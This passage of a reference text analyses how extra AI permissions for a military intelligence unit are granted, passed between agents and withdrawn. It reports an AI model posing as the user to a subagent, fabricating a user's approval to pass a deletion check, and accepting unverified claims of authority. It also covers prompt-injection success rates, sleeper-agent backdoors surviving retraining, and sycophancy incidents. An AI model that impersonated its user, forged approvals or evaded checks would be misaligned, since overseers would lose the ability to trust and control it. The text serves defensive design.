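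*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels that suit permissions well. In descending order, they are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, per-user configuration, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. WD-3 belongs at the third level. The agency's general rules could then overrule it, but an analyst could not widen it in a message, and text in a captured letter could not create a new permission. A hierarchy of k levels has k(k − 1)/2 pairs that can conflict, so with five levels the model must learn which level takes priority in each of ten pairs.

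According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), current models are mostly trained on a fixed set of fewer than five instruction levels, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. A unit that wanted separate levels for the agency, the team and the individual would be relying on an unproven ability.

Models differ in how they handle even two levels of instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Some followed the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and others were unaffected by where the instruction appeared. Within Google's Gemma-4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. In a closer test on four conflicts, it obeyed the system prompt 13% of the time, and adjusting its activations raised this to 53%. All the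 conflicts were about formatting, wording and style, because software can check those automatically. The results therefore don't show whether a model that ignores a system prompt's limit on answer length would also ignore its restriction on discussing explosives.

The programs that grade these models have the same weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested judge models on pairs of replies to conflicting instructions. Most did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to prefer the reply that followed the user and broke the system prompt. In the unit's 30,000 trials, a judge with this bias could pass a reply that gives an analyst requested advice on improving a rocket, treating it as helpful. Testers should show the judge the grant and first check its verdicts on replies that people have marked as forbidden. The benchmark's conflicts were simple and lasted at most two turns,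 so results could differ in longer conversations.

False claims of authority are a special case of the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a model that the company released in September, includes a measure called "accepting unverifiable authorization". It covers cases where a model treats an unsupported claim of permission as proven and then does what it would otherwise decline. An investigating model ran about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a second model scored them. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims more readily than Claude Opus 5 and about as readily as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

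Those scores are useful only for comparing models. Anthropic cautions that their absolute values depend on the scenarios it chose, and both the investigator and the judge were its own models. The finding still matters for text grants, because a grant works only if the model believes it. A model that dismissed every claim of permission would be useless to the six analysts, but one that believed every claim would give the thirty-four the same latitude if they typed it. Training has to teach the model to believe only claims that come through the right channel, and the measurements above suggest that many models do not do this reliably.

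An enforced setting does not have this weakness, because the software checks a list and ignores what anyone has typed. A changed model (w′) behind an access list also avoids it, though an analyst with access could still persuade the model to exceed the approval.

### Agents that pass permissions on

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a file system or a browser. It may start subagents, which are copies of a model that handle parts of the task. Whatever the main agent writes to a subagent becomes the subagent's context. If the main agent has WD-3 in its context, it can copy the paragraph, shorten it or leave out the second line, and the subagent has no independent way to check the version it receives.

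Anthropic found cases of this in its own offices. A subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and, posing as the user, told it not to ask for confirmation. The user had only written "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command.

In a second case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 passed the check with a quotation the user had never written. The check relied on written approval, which a language model can generate itself. A better check would look for an approval that the user's own account had recorded in the software.

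Both cases were rare. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored, and describes it as aimed at finishing the user's task. The unit's testers were trying to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 too. But a completion is one step of a model's work, and an agent may take hundreds of steps for a single request, so an office that relied on agents would see such cases sooner than the figure suggests. The figure also covers only what Anthropic's monitors caught.

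The remedy is for the software, rather than the agents, to give WD-3 to the main agent and to each subagent that needs it. A copy rewritten by an agent then has no special authority, at least with a model that respects the hierarchy. The principle of least privilege is also a reason to give the paragraph to fewer agents, since a subagent that only sorts pages by date, for example, does not need it.

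People pass permissions on as well. The rule g(u, t) checks an account, so an analyst who leaves her workstation unlocked gives her permissions to whoever sits down. Weight changes behind an access list have the same gap. The gap widens when another company runs the service, since the model's provider may then know little about who is asking. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI writes that it may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose of a request when its own permissive model runs on third-party platforms, and that it may limit access there for that reason.

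### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both products of 2026, show both approaches at work, though in cybersecurity and biology rather than military intelligence. Anthropic says the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is the public version. A small detector reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks like cyber work to a second model, which decides whether to block it. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that access is currently limited to certain US organisations. Anthropic used the same design in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

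Mythos is what this reference calls an enforced setting, because the difference is in the software rather than in a paragraph telling the model whom to trust.

OpenAI instead changed the weights in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less in legitimate security work. It also gave the model new abilities, such as analysing compiled software without the source code. Only the smallest group of customers, those in the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, can use it. Customers in the lower tiers use the existing models with less restrictive safeguards, so OpenAI uses enforced settings as well.

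| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the public model | Same weights, relaxed safeguards | Further training |
| Users | Vetted people and organisations | Highest tiers of an access programme |
| Subjects | Relaxed separately for life sciences and, later, cyber | Refusals lowered for cyber work |
| Effect on ordinary users | None through the weights | None, as long as the access list holds |

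Both companies use a list to control who has access. Anthropic can restrict purposes more precisely, because it can relax the life sciences safeguards for a laboratory and leave the cyber safeguards in place without further training. OpenAI would need tests to show that GPT-5.4-Cyber has not also become more permissive about biology, and its announcement includes none. OpenAI does write that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment.

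Anthropic can also limit a permission's purpose through the design of a product. Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers benefit from the more permissive configuration but cannot ask it arbitrary questions. The unit could do the same with a tool that accepts only captured documents and returns only a translation and a hazard assessment. The six might then need no general permission.

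Even with identical weights, the two groups can get replies from different models. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a cyber request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested the effect on coding tasks, using hidden instructions in files or web pages that tried to take over the task. With one set of attacks, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all of them against replies from Opus 4.8 and none in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This comparison somewhat favors Fable 5.1, because the safeguards had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. An inspector who reads "Fable 5.1" in a log could easily credit the reply to the wrong weights, so the log needs to record which model answered.

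Sharing weights also creates a more serious risk. Everyone who uses Fable 5.1 uses the same model as the vetted users, behind filters. Someone who gets past the filters can get anything the model itself does not refuse. Anthropic considers getting past them extremely difficult but not impossible, and had found no critical case when it released the model. OpenAI's public GPT-5.4 keeps its stricter refusals, which still apply if a filter fails.

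The six analysts' unit would face the same choice. Switching the filter off for six accounts helps only a little while the model itself still refuses. For the switch to help more, the vendor would have to supply a shared model that refuses less, and the filter would then be the main safeguard preventing the other thirty-four people from getting the weapons answers.

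## Withdrawing a permission and undoing a weight change

The permission for the six analysts runs until 29 May. From the next day, the model should respond to them as it does to the other thirty-four. "Undoing" the latitude can mean any of four operations, and the choice depends on how the unit granted it in the first place:

| Operation | What happens | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The software stops applying a permission grant | w, which never changed |
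| Rollback | The operator loads an earlier checkpoint in place of w′ | w, as saved |
| Retraining | Engineers train w′ further until the behaviour stops | A third version, w″ |
| Recall | The supplier gets back or destroys every copy of w′ it handed over | None left with the customer |

Recall concerns copies on a customer's own network. Removing a model from many systems, as the Pentagon has been doing with Claude, is a different task from changing how the model behaves.

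### Leaving the paragraph out

The best argument for text grants is about how they end:

1. The weights and the context together determine the probability of every response.
2. During the grant, the software adds the paragraph c to each request x, so the analysts get responses from p(y | x, c; w).
3. After the grant, the software leaves c out. The weights are still w, and nothing else that the grant produced reaches the model.
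4. The analysts therefore get responses from p(y | x; w), as they did before 1 March.

The unit doesn't need 30,000 trials to confirm this conclusion, because a model cannot respond to a paragraph it does not receive. Leaving the paragraph out also removes effects that nobody noticed. If WD-3 had made the model freer about surveillance as well as rockets, that effect would disappear too.

This depends on step 3, which assumes that the weights have not changed and that nothing else persists. A new model from the vendor in April would break the assumption about weights, but it would do little harm. The unit wants the six to get the same responses as the thirty-four, and everyone would have the new model. It would be worse if the vendor had trained that model on the six analysts' transcripts. Some of the latitude might then be in the weights, much as ChatGPT's goblins spread from one personality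 to later models, and removing the paragraph would not affect it.

The assumption that nothing persists is easier to break. If the grant left behind anything, s, that still reaches the model, the analysts get p(y | x, s; w), and s may have much the same effect as c.

### What a grant can leave behind

Many agents keep notes between tasks. On 20 May, an agent working for account A17 might save the note "This user may have full technical detail on fuzes." On 30 May the software leaves out WD-3 but loads the note, which means nearly the same thing. The note has no end date and no ban on improving the devices, and no official approved it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, found that instructions left in a session, a memory or a saved skill file can affect an agent's later actions.

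Saved files can also expose the results of a grant to people who never had the grant. Suppose the agent wrote a 40-page assessment of the rocket motors and saved it in a shared folder. If one of the thirty-four asks for a summary of that folder in July, the assessment becomes part of x. The model may well summarise it, because summarising a colleague's report looks like ordinary office work.

A conversation that started on 29 May may still be open the next morning. The software can remove WD-3 from the top, but the model's detailed answers about fuzes remain further down. Liu and colleagues' results with Gemini suggest that such answers could influence the next ones, although they studied reckless advice, not refusals. As an easy precaution, the software should close every session that carried the grant and make the analysts start new ones.

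Copies of the paragraph are another risk. If the main agent copied WD-3 into a subagent's instructions, removing it from the main agent's context leaves that copy in place. A nightly job that an agent set up in April to analyse new scans could still be relying on that copy in August, with no analyst signed in.

The unit cannot take back the answers analysts have already received. By the end of the 90 days, the six would have received about 19,000 replies and printed, forwarded and quoted some of them. If the audit log records the grant, the unit can list the replies given under it. If all forty analysts had shared a changed model, the list would include every reply since the servers loaded w′.

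All of these problems also apply to weight changes. A rollback leaves the notes, files, open sessions and old replies in place, and the note about fuzes would affect the restored model just as it affects one whose weights never changed.

The unit can look for leftovers directly, because they only have an effect if they enter the context. On 30 May, engineers can save the full context the software builds for A17 and compare it with the context for an analyst who never had the grant. They should be able to explain every difference. They can also send the same 300 borderline requests from both accounts. If the model normally refuses 40% of them, this test would detect a difference of about eight percentage points in refusal rates, enough to reveal a forgotten copy of WD-3 but possibly not a vague note. Deleting leftovers is much easier if the software labels each note, file and session with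 the grant's number when creating it.

### Permissions that someone has passed on

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a method for granting and revoking permissions in System R, an IBM research database. A user who creates a table can let others read or change it and can let them pass those privileges on. When someone revokes a grant, the system's permission records must end up as if that grant had never occurred.

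This rule makes revocation cascade. If A gives a privilege to X, and X passes it to Y, then revoking X's privilege also revokes Y's, because X could not have passed on something X never had. It is less obvious what should happen when X has two sources. In a simplified version of Griffiths and Wade's example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | B lets X delete rows and pass the privilege on |
| 25 | X lets Y delete rows |
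| 30 | C lets X delete rows and pass the privilege on |
| 35 | B revokes X's privilege |

X can still delete rows because C also granted the privilege, but Y cannot, because B was X's only source at time 25. The software finds the time of X's earliest remaining grant, which is 30, and cancels every grant of the privilege that X made before then. Checking the times also prevents two users from keeping a withdrawn privilege by granting it to each other.

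The unit's agents need similar records. If the main agent passes WD-3 to five subagents and one of those passes it to another, the software should record each transfer, so that a single instruction on 30 May revokes every copy.

Griffiths and Wade also let users label a grant. Revoking a labelled grant ends everything passed on under that label, even if the person who passed it on has the same privilege from someone else. In the example, B could not predict whether X would keep the privilege, because B could not see what C had granted. A label on WD-3 would let the security officer end it throughout a chain of agents without knowing what other permissions the agents had.

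Cascading can remove permissions that should stay in place. Suppose the head of the weapons-document team, who issued the six grants, moves to another post in April and the unit cancels her authority. A strict cascade would end the analysts' permissions in the middle of their work. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a type of revocation that does not cascade, which would suit this case. If the unit instead discovered that she had never had the authority to issue the grants, it would want the cascade.

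Griffiths and Wade claim only that the permission records return to their earlier state. They state that they do not try to stop authorised users from copying data to people without access, so their method would not solve the unit's problem with the 19,000 replies.

### How long a withdrawal takes

A grant with an expiry date ends automatically on that date, and a server with a correct clock can enforce the expiry even without an outside connection.

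Ending a grant early is harder. Suppose that in April a thief starts using account A17, or that WD-3 turns out to make the model give advice on improving rockets. The exposure window is the time from the start of the problem until the last system stops applying the permission:

exposure window = detection + decision + propagation.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how each system checks permissions. Many services use tokens, strings of characters that show what a user or program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard for cancelling tokens, describes the main options. A token can be a reference that the service checks with the issuing server at every use, so that a revocation applies to the next request. Or it can be self-contained, so that the service accepts it without checking with the issuer and may keep accepting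 it after the issuer has cancelled it. As a compromise, the issuer can give out short-lived tokens that the user's software has to renew. Cancelling the right to renew then ends access when the current token expires.

Suppose the unit takes two hours to notice a problem and half an hour to decide what to do. The table uses these times, an eight-hour working day and 50 requests per analyst per day, all of them assumptions for illustration:

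| How systems learn of the withdrawal | Propagation | Longest window | Most requests the six could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks every request | Almost none | 2.5 hours | About 94 |
| Credentials last eight hours | Up to 8 hours | 10.5 hours | 300 |
| An isolated network gets updates once a week | Up to 168 hours | 170.5 hours | About 1,600 |

The longest windows occur when the official decides just after a renewal or update. The average wait would be half as long, making the total window 6.5 hours with eight-hour credentials and 86.5 hours with weekly updates. If the software checks every request, the unit can shorten the window only by detecting problems or making decisions faster. On the isolated network, noticing the problem an hour sooner would make little difference.

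Long tasks can add to these figures. System R checked a user's authorisation for a table once per transaction, so a revocation after the check had no effect until the transaction ended. Similarly, if software checks an agent's permission only at the start of a six-hour task, the agent could keep that permission for up to six hours after its withdrawal.

The unit also needs confirmation that a revocation has taken effect. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, if software asks a server to revoke a token and gets a reply that the service is unavailable, it must treat the token as still existing. The unit should likewise treat a grant on an isolated network as active until someone confirms that the servers there have applied the update. A thief may also have several tokens for different services. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an internet draft that is not yet a standard, proposes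 a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens and makes the user sign in again.

These calculations apply equally to a weight change behind an access list. If the unit routes six accounts to w′, removing A17 from the list takes effect as quickly as leaving a paragraph out of the context. The two approaches differ more when the unit wants to change the model itself.

### Going back to a saved checkpoint

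If the unit kept the approved checkpoint, it can load w in place of w′ and check the hash to confirm that it is the right file. The analysts then get p(y | x; w) again. This rollback is as exact as revoking a text grant by leaving out the paragraph. It removes every effect of the change, including any that nobody found, so the unit does not have to test whether the old behaviour has returned.

Restoring w also removes every later improvement. Suppose engineers trained the model on weapons documents in March, on the dialect in the captured letters in April, and on correct range calculations in May, each time starting from the previous version. Restoring w would remove all three, even though the unit only wanted to remove the weapons training. With a text grant, the unit could have made the April and May improvements to the shared weights and kept them when it left out WD-3.

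Engineers could try to subtract only the March training. They know ΔW for that stage, so the subtraction is easy, but nobody has tested the resulting model. The later adjustments were made to a model that already included the weapons training, and the effects of separate weight changes do not simply add up. Going back to w and repeating the April and May training would be safer, but it takes more work and the new model would need its own trials. An adapter would make the weapons training easier to separate, provided the later training did not depend on it.

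Saving checkpoints during training gives engineers more versions of the model to go back to. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and could accidentally cause broad misbehaviour. In its experiments with insecure code, a model trained for 40 steps gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while one stopped at step 8 had learned the task without giving such answers. Where stopping early reduced performance, models stopped at 75–87% of task progress still stayed aligned.

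For the six analysts, an earlier checkpoint from the same training run could limit side effects and keep much of what the model had learned about weapons. It could not withdraw the permission, because a model that has learned the task still gives all forty analysts the extra latitude.

### Training a behaviour back out

If nobody kept w, or if the later improvements are too valuable to lose, engineers can continue training until the unwanted behaviour stops. This produces a third set of weights, w″. The unit can test whether p(y | x; w″) is close to p(y | x; w) on selected requests, but nothing guarantees that the two distributions are the same.

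Some studies have found that further training can quickly reverse misalignment caused by an earlier weight change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous reply. The same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two other studies that found quick ways to realign such models.

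The OpenAI results also show the method's limits. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on a different subject may mostly suppress the wider misbehaviour, while examples from the original subject do more to reverse the original training. They warn that the findings apply only to this kind of misalignment.

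*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) casts some doubt on the speed of recovery. The researchers trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, and they conclude that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared.

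The paper tested only one base model and gives more detail on the renewed misalignment than on how slowly the model recovered. Each test used only 400 answers, so a result of zero would be compatible with a misalignment rate of about 0.75%. The finding is still a useful warning about measurement, because if the unit's retraining examples were all long, careful refusals, the model might learn to write longer answers while remaining willing to explain fuzes to everyone.

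Behaviour that depends on a cue is harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive standard safety training, including training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, that training taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

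Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem without deliberately planting a backdoor. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Even after the full 10,000, models could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Dubiński and colleagues consider such training worthwhile because it often reduces the misbehaviour even when the cues are present.

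These findings probably differ because of what the retraining examples contain. Training mainly corrects the mistakes a model makes on the examples it receives. The misaligned models that quickly recovered had misbehaved in ordinary conversation, so ordinary examples corrected them. A model that misbehaves only in response to a certain cue does nothing wrong on examples without that cue, so training on them corrects little.

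Unlike someone dealing with a planted backdoor, the unit's engineers would know which inputs make the model more permissive. They could include captured drawings and test notes in the retraining data and teach the model to refuse them as the original did. That could restore most of the refusals, but the model would probably retain what it learned from the 4,000 weapons documents.

Researchers use the term "unlearning" for attempts to remove knowledge itself. A natural standard for success is that the model should behave like one that never had the training. For the unit, that model is w, and if the unit still had w, it would not need unlearning. Without w, engineers can only test whether w″ reveals the knowledge, and a model that fails to explain a fuze in 300 attempts may still explain it when the request is worded differently. If removing refusals had also made the model more likely to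 repeat popular misconceptions, as it did in EdgeRunner's experiment, retraining it to refuse again would not necessarily correct that.

### Two faults that companies had to reverse in 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with comments about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI attributes the replies to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes.

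Users noticed the behaviour first, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. It was easy to notice because Grok replies in public and brought up white genocide even when one user posted a photograph from a dog show. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the behaviour lasted a few hours, and Newsday (2025) reports that fixes came the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change, but the company's statement, published late the following day, does not include the time of the reversal.

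Reversing a change cannot remove the replies Grok has already posted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of them, which was possible only because X was hosting them. Screenshots that users had already taken were unaffected.

In late April 2025, a change to the weights of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

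OpenAI's tests had not detected the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. OpenAI had combined several changes in it, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

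| | Grok | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | System prompt | Weights |
| Fault began | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific | 24 April, as the rollout started |
| How it came to light | X users saw strange public replies | Usage data and user feedback, by 27 April |
| First fix | The same day | System prompt edit, late on 27 April |
| Full reversal | Within hours, according to news reports | Rollback from 28 April, taking about 24 hours |
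| Company's detailed explanation | 15 May | 2 May |

Changing the prompt took a few hours, while undoing the weight change took about five days, counting from the start of the rollout. Those five days include about three for OpenAI to recognise the fault and up to one more to begin the rollback, so even an instant rollback would have shortened the exposure window by only about a day.

OpenAI's problem was also much harder to detect. Anyone could see that a reply about South Africa did not belong under a photograph of a dog, but excessive flattery is noticeable mainly as a pattern across many private conversations. A prompt edit that made Grok slightly more flattering might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

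The services differed in size and purpose too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and the company said the rollback took 24 hours partly to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version before paying users did. A unit with forty analysts and one server could probably switch checkpoints much faster. Neither company was withdrawing a permission from a particular group of users, so the incidents do not show how long that would take.

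OpenAI's response is more informative than the comparison between companies because OpenAI used both methods on the same fault. It edited the prompt first, which by its own account quickly mitigated much of the harm, but it still replaced the weights. A unit with a faulty checkpoint could do the same, adding a restrictive paragraph to the prompt for all forty analysts while it prepares the rollback. The unit should not rely on that paragraph for long, since the model might follow it only some of the time.

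Grok also had a longer-lasting fault outside the weights. In July 2025, a code update led the bot to post Nazi references, sometimes unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) gives the duration as 16 hours. xAI paused the replies, then removed the outdated code and rebuilt the system around it.

After the May incident, xAI had promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could review every change. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that one of the instructions the company blamed for the July fault was missing from the published history. He thought xAI's manual process was not good enough and that the company needed to update the published prompts automatically. The unit's software should also automatically save every version of WD-3, along with any text the software adds around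 the paragraph. Otherwise, the unit will not be able to confirm later that all of the text has been removed.

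## Who can check and who can withdraw on a classified network

The security officer can end WD-3 for the six analysts by editing a list, because the unit's own software adds the paragraph that grants it. If a contractor ran that software, the officer would have to ask the contractor to end it. If the model's maker ran it, the maker could also end the permission even if the officer wanted to keep it. Who can revoke a permission therefore depends on who runs the software, and whoever runs the servers usually holds the logs too.

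On a classified network, the company that made the model may have no access at all. In 2026 this became the subject of two lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI can still do after delivery

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who built the Anthropic team that brings Claude to national security agencies, said in a sworn declaration that Claude runs on an isolated network managed by a contractor and that Anthropic loses all access once it is there, according to AIChief. He said the company has no remote kill switch, hidden backdoor or way to push an update. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated this on 22 April to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

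A company in a lawsuit has an interest in making such statements, but the government did not rebut them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model and cannot read the department's prompts. Anthropic cannot see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records either. Its contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means to enforce them. If an official had broken either ban, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press or not at all. Its only remaining influence was the training already in the weights, which might make the model refuse.

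OpenAI describes nearly the reverse for its cloud-only classified service. It puts no models on equipment in the field, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, and runs and updates the classifiers, the programs that sort requests into allowed and suspect. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the service. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions.

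| Power | Claude Gov on classified systems | OpenAI's classified service, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the filters | Anthropic cannot | OpenAI |
| Check how people use the model | The department and its contractors | OpenAI says it can |
| Enforce usage limits | Contract only | Contract and classifiers |
| Stop the service | The department or its contractor | OpenAI could terminate after a breach |

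OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how its staff would see enough of the classified traffic to check it. A classifier can detect that a request involves a list of phone records, but not whether the people on the list are Americans or whether an official had legal authority to collect the records. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", so someone who knows the case would have to judge whether the use is lawful.

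### The Pentagon's argument, premise by premise

In autumn 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of national security systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

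Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. His argument depends on four premises:

1. Military operations depend on the model.
2. The supplier can disable or alter the model, or withhold permission, during an operation.
3. This supplier might do so, because it objects to some lawful uses.
4. No milder measure than exclusion would protect the department.

The first premise is well supported. Anthropic itself listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude.

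The second premise is partly technical and partly contractual. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model's weights stay fixed, so to change it Anthropic would have to supply a replacement, which the cloud provider and the department would test before anyone used it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government has since backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

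The contractual claim is stronger. Michael declared that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If so, a commander might have needed the company's consent at a critical moment. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the call was a way to relax an existing limit. A commander who skipped the call would have breached the contract, but Anthropic could not have switched the model off in response.

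For the third premise, Michael relied on Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press and on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

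The fourth premise has almost no support in the record, which describes no milder measure that the department considered. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the Secretary should have considered narrower procurement actions and "operational controls". The department could also have kept a second model tested and ready. According to Vincent, Michael later told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour in the weights, which would be a real danger, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

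Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a version of the argument that does not depend on sabotage. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. This seems right as a rule for buying software, because a military should not depend on a permission that a company can withdraw during operations.

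The rule applies at least as strongly to OpenAI, though. A company that runs and updates the filters on a live service could block a request that worked the day before, whether deliberately or through a faulty update. The clauses OpenAI published don't limit when it may change its filters. Other clauses may do so, or the department may trust OpenAI more. Either way, the department excluded a company that had less technical control over operations than the one it signed with on the same day.

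### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case covered the presidential order, Hegseth's directive and a designation under one defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its authority under the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may subvert a system. She also noted that the department was free to choose another AI vendor.

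The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the designation under a separate law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

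Much of the disagreement is about whether the supplier's motive matters. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the majority's reasoning as quoted in Anthropic's later petition. The majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" broadly to include operating or controlling a system. In its view, the law therefore "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company can count as a risk without hostile intent. A vendor that runs its own safety stack inside a military service would seem to "operate" part of the system, although the Secretary decides whom to designate.

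Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The designation still stood when that article appeared on 20 November.

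### Putting the switch in the agency's hands

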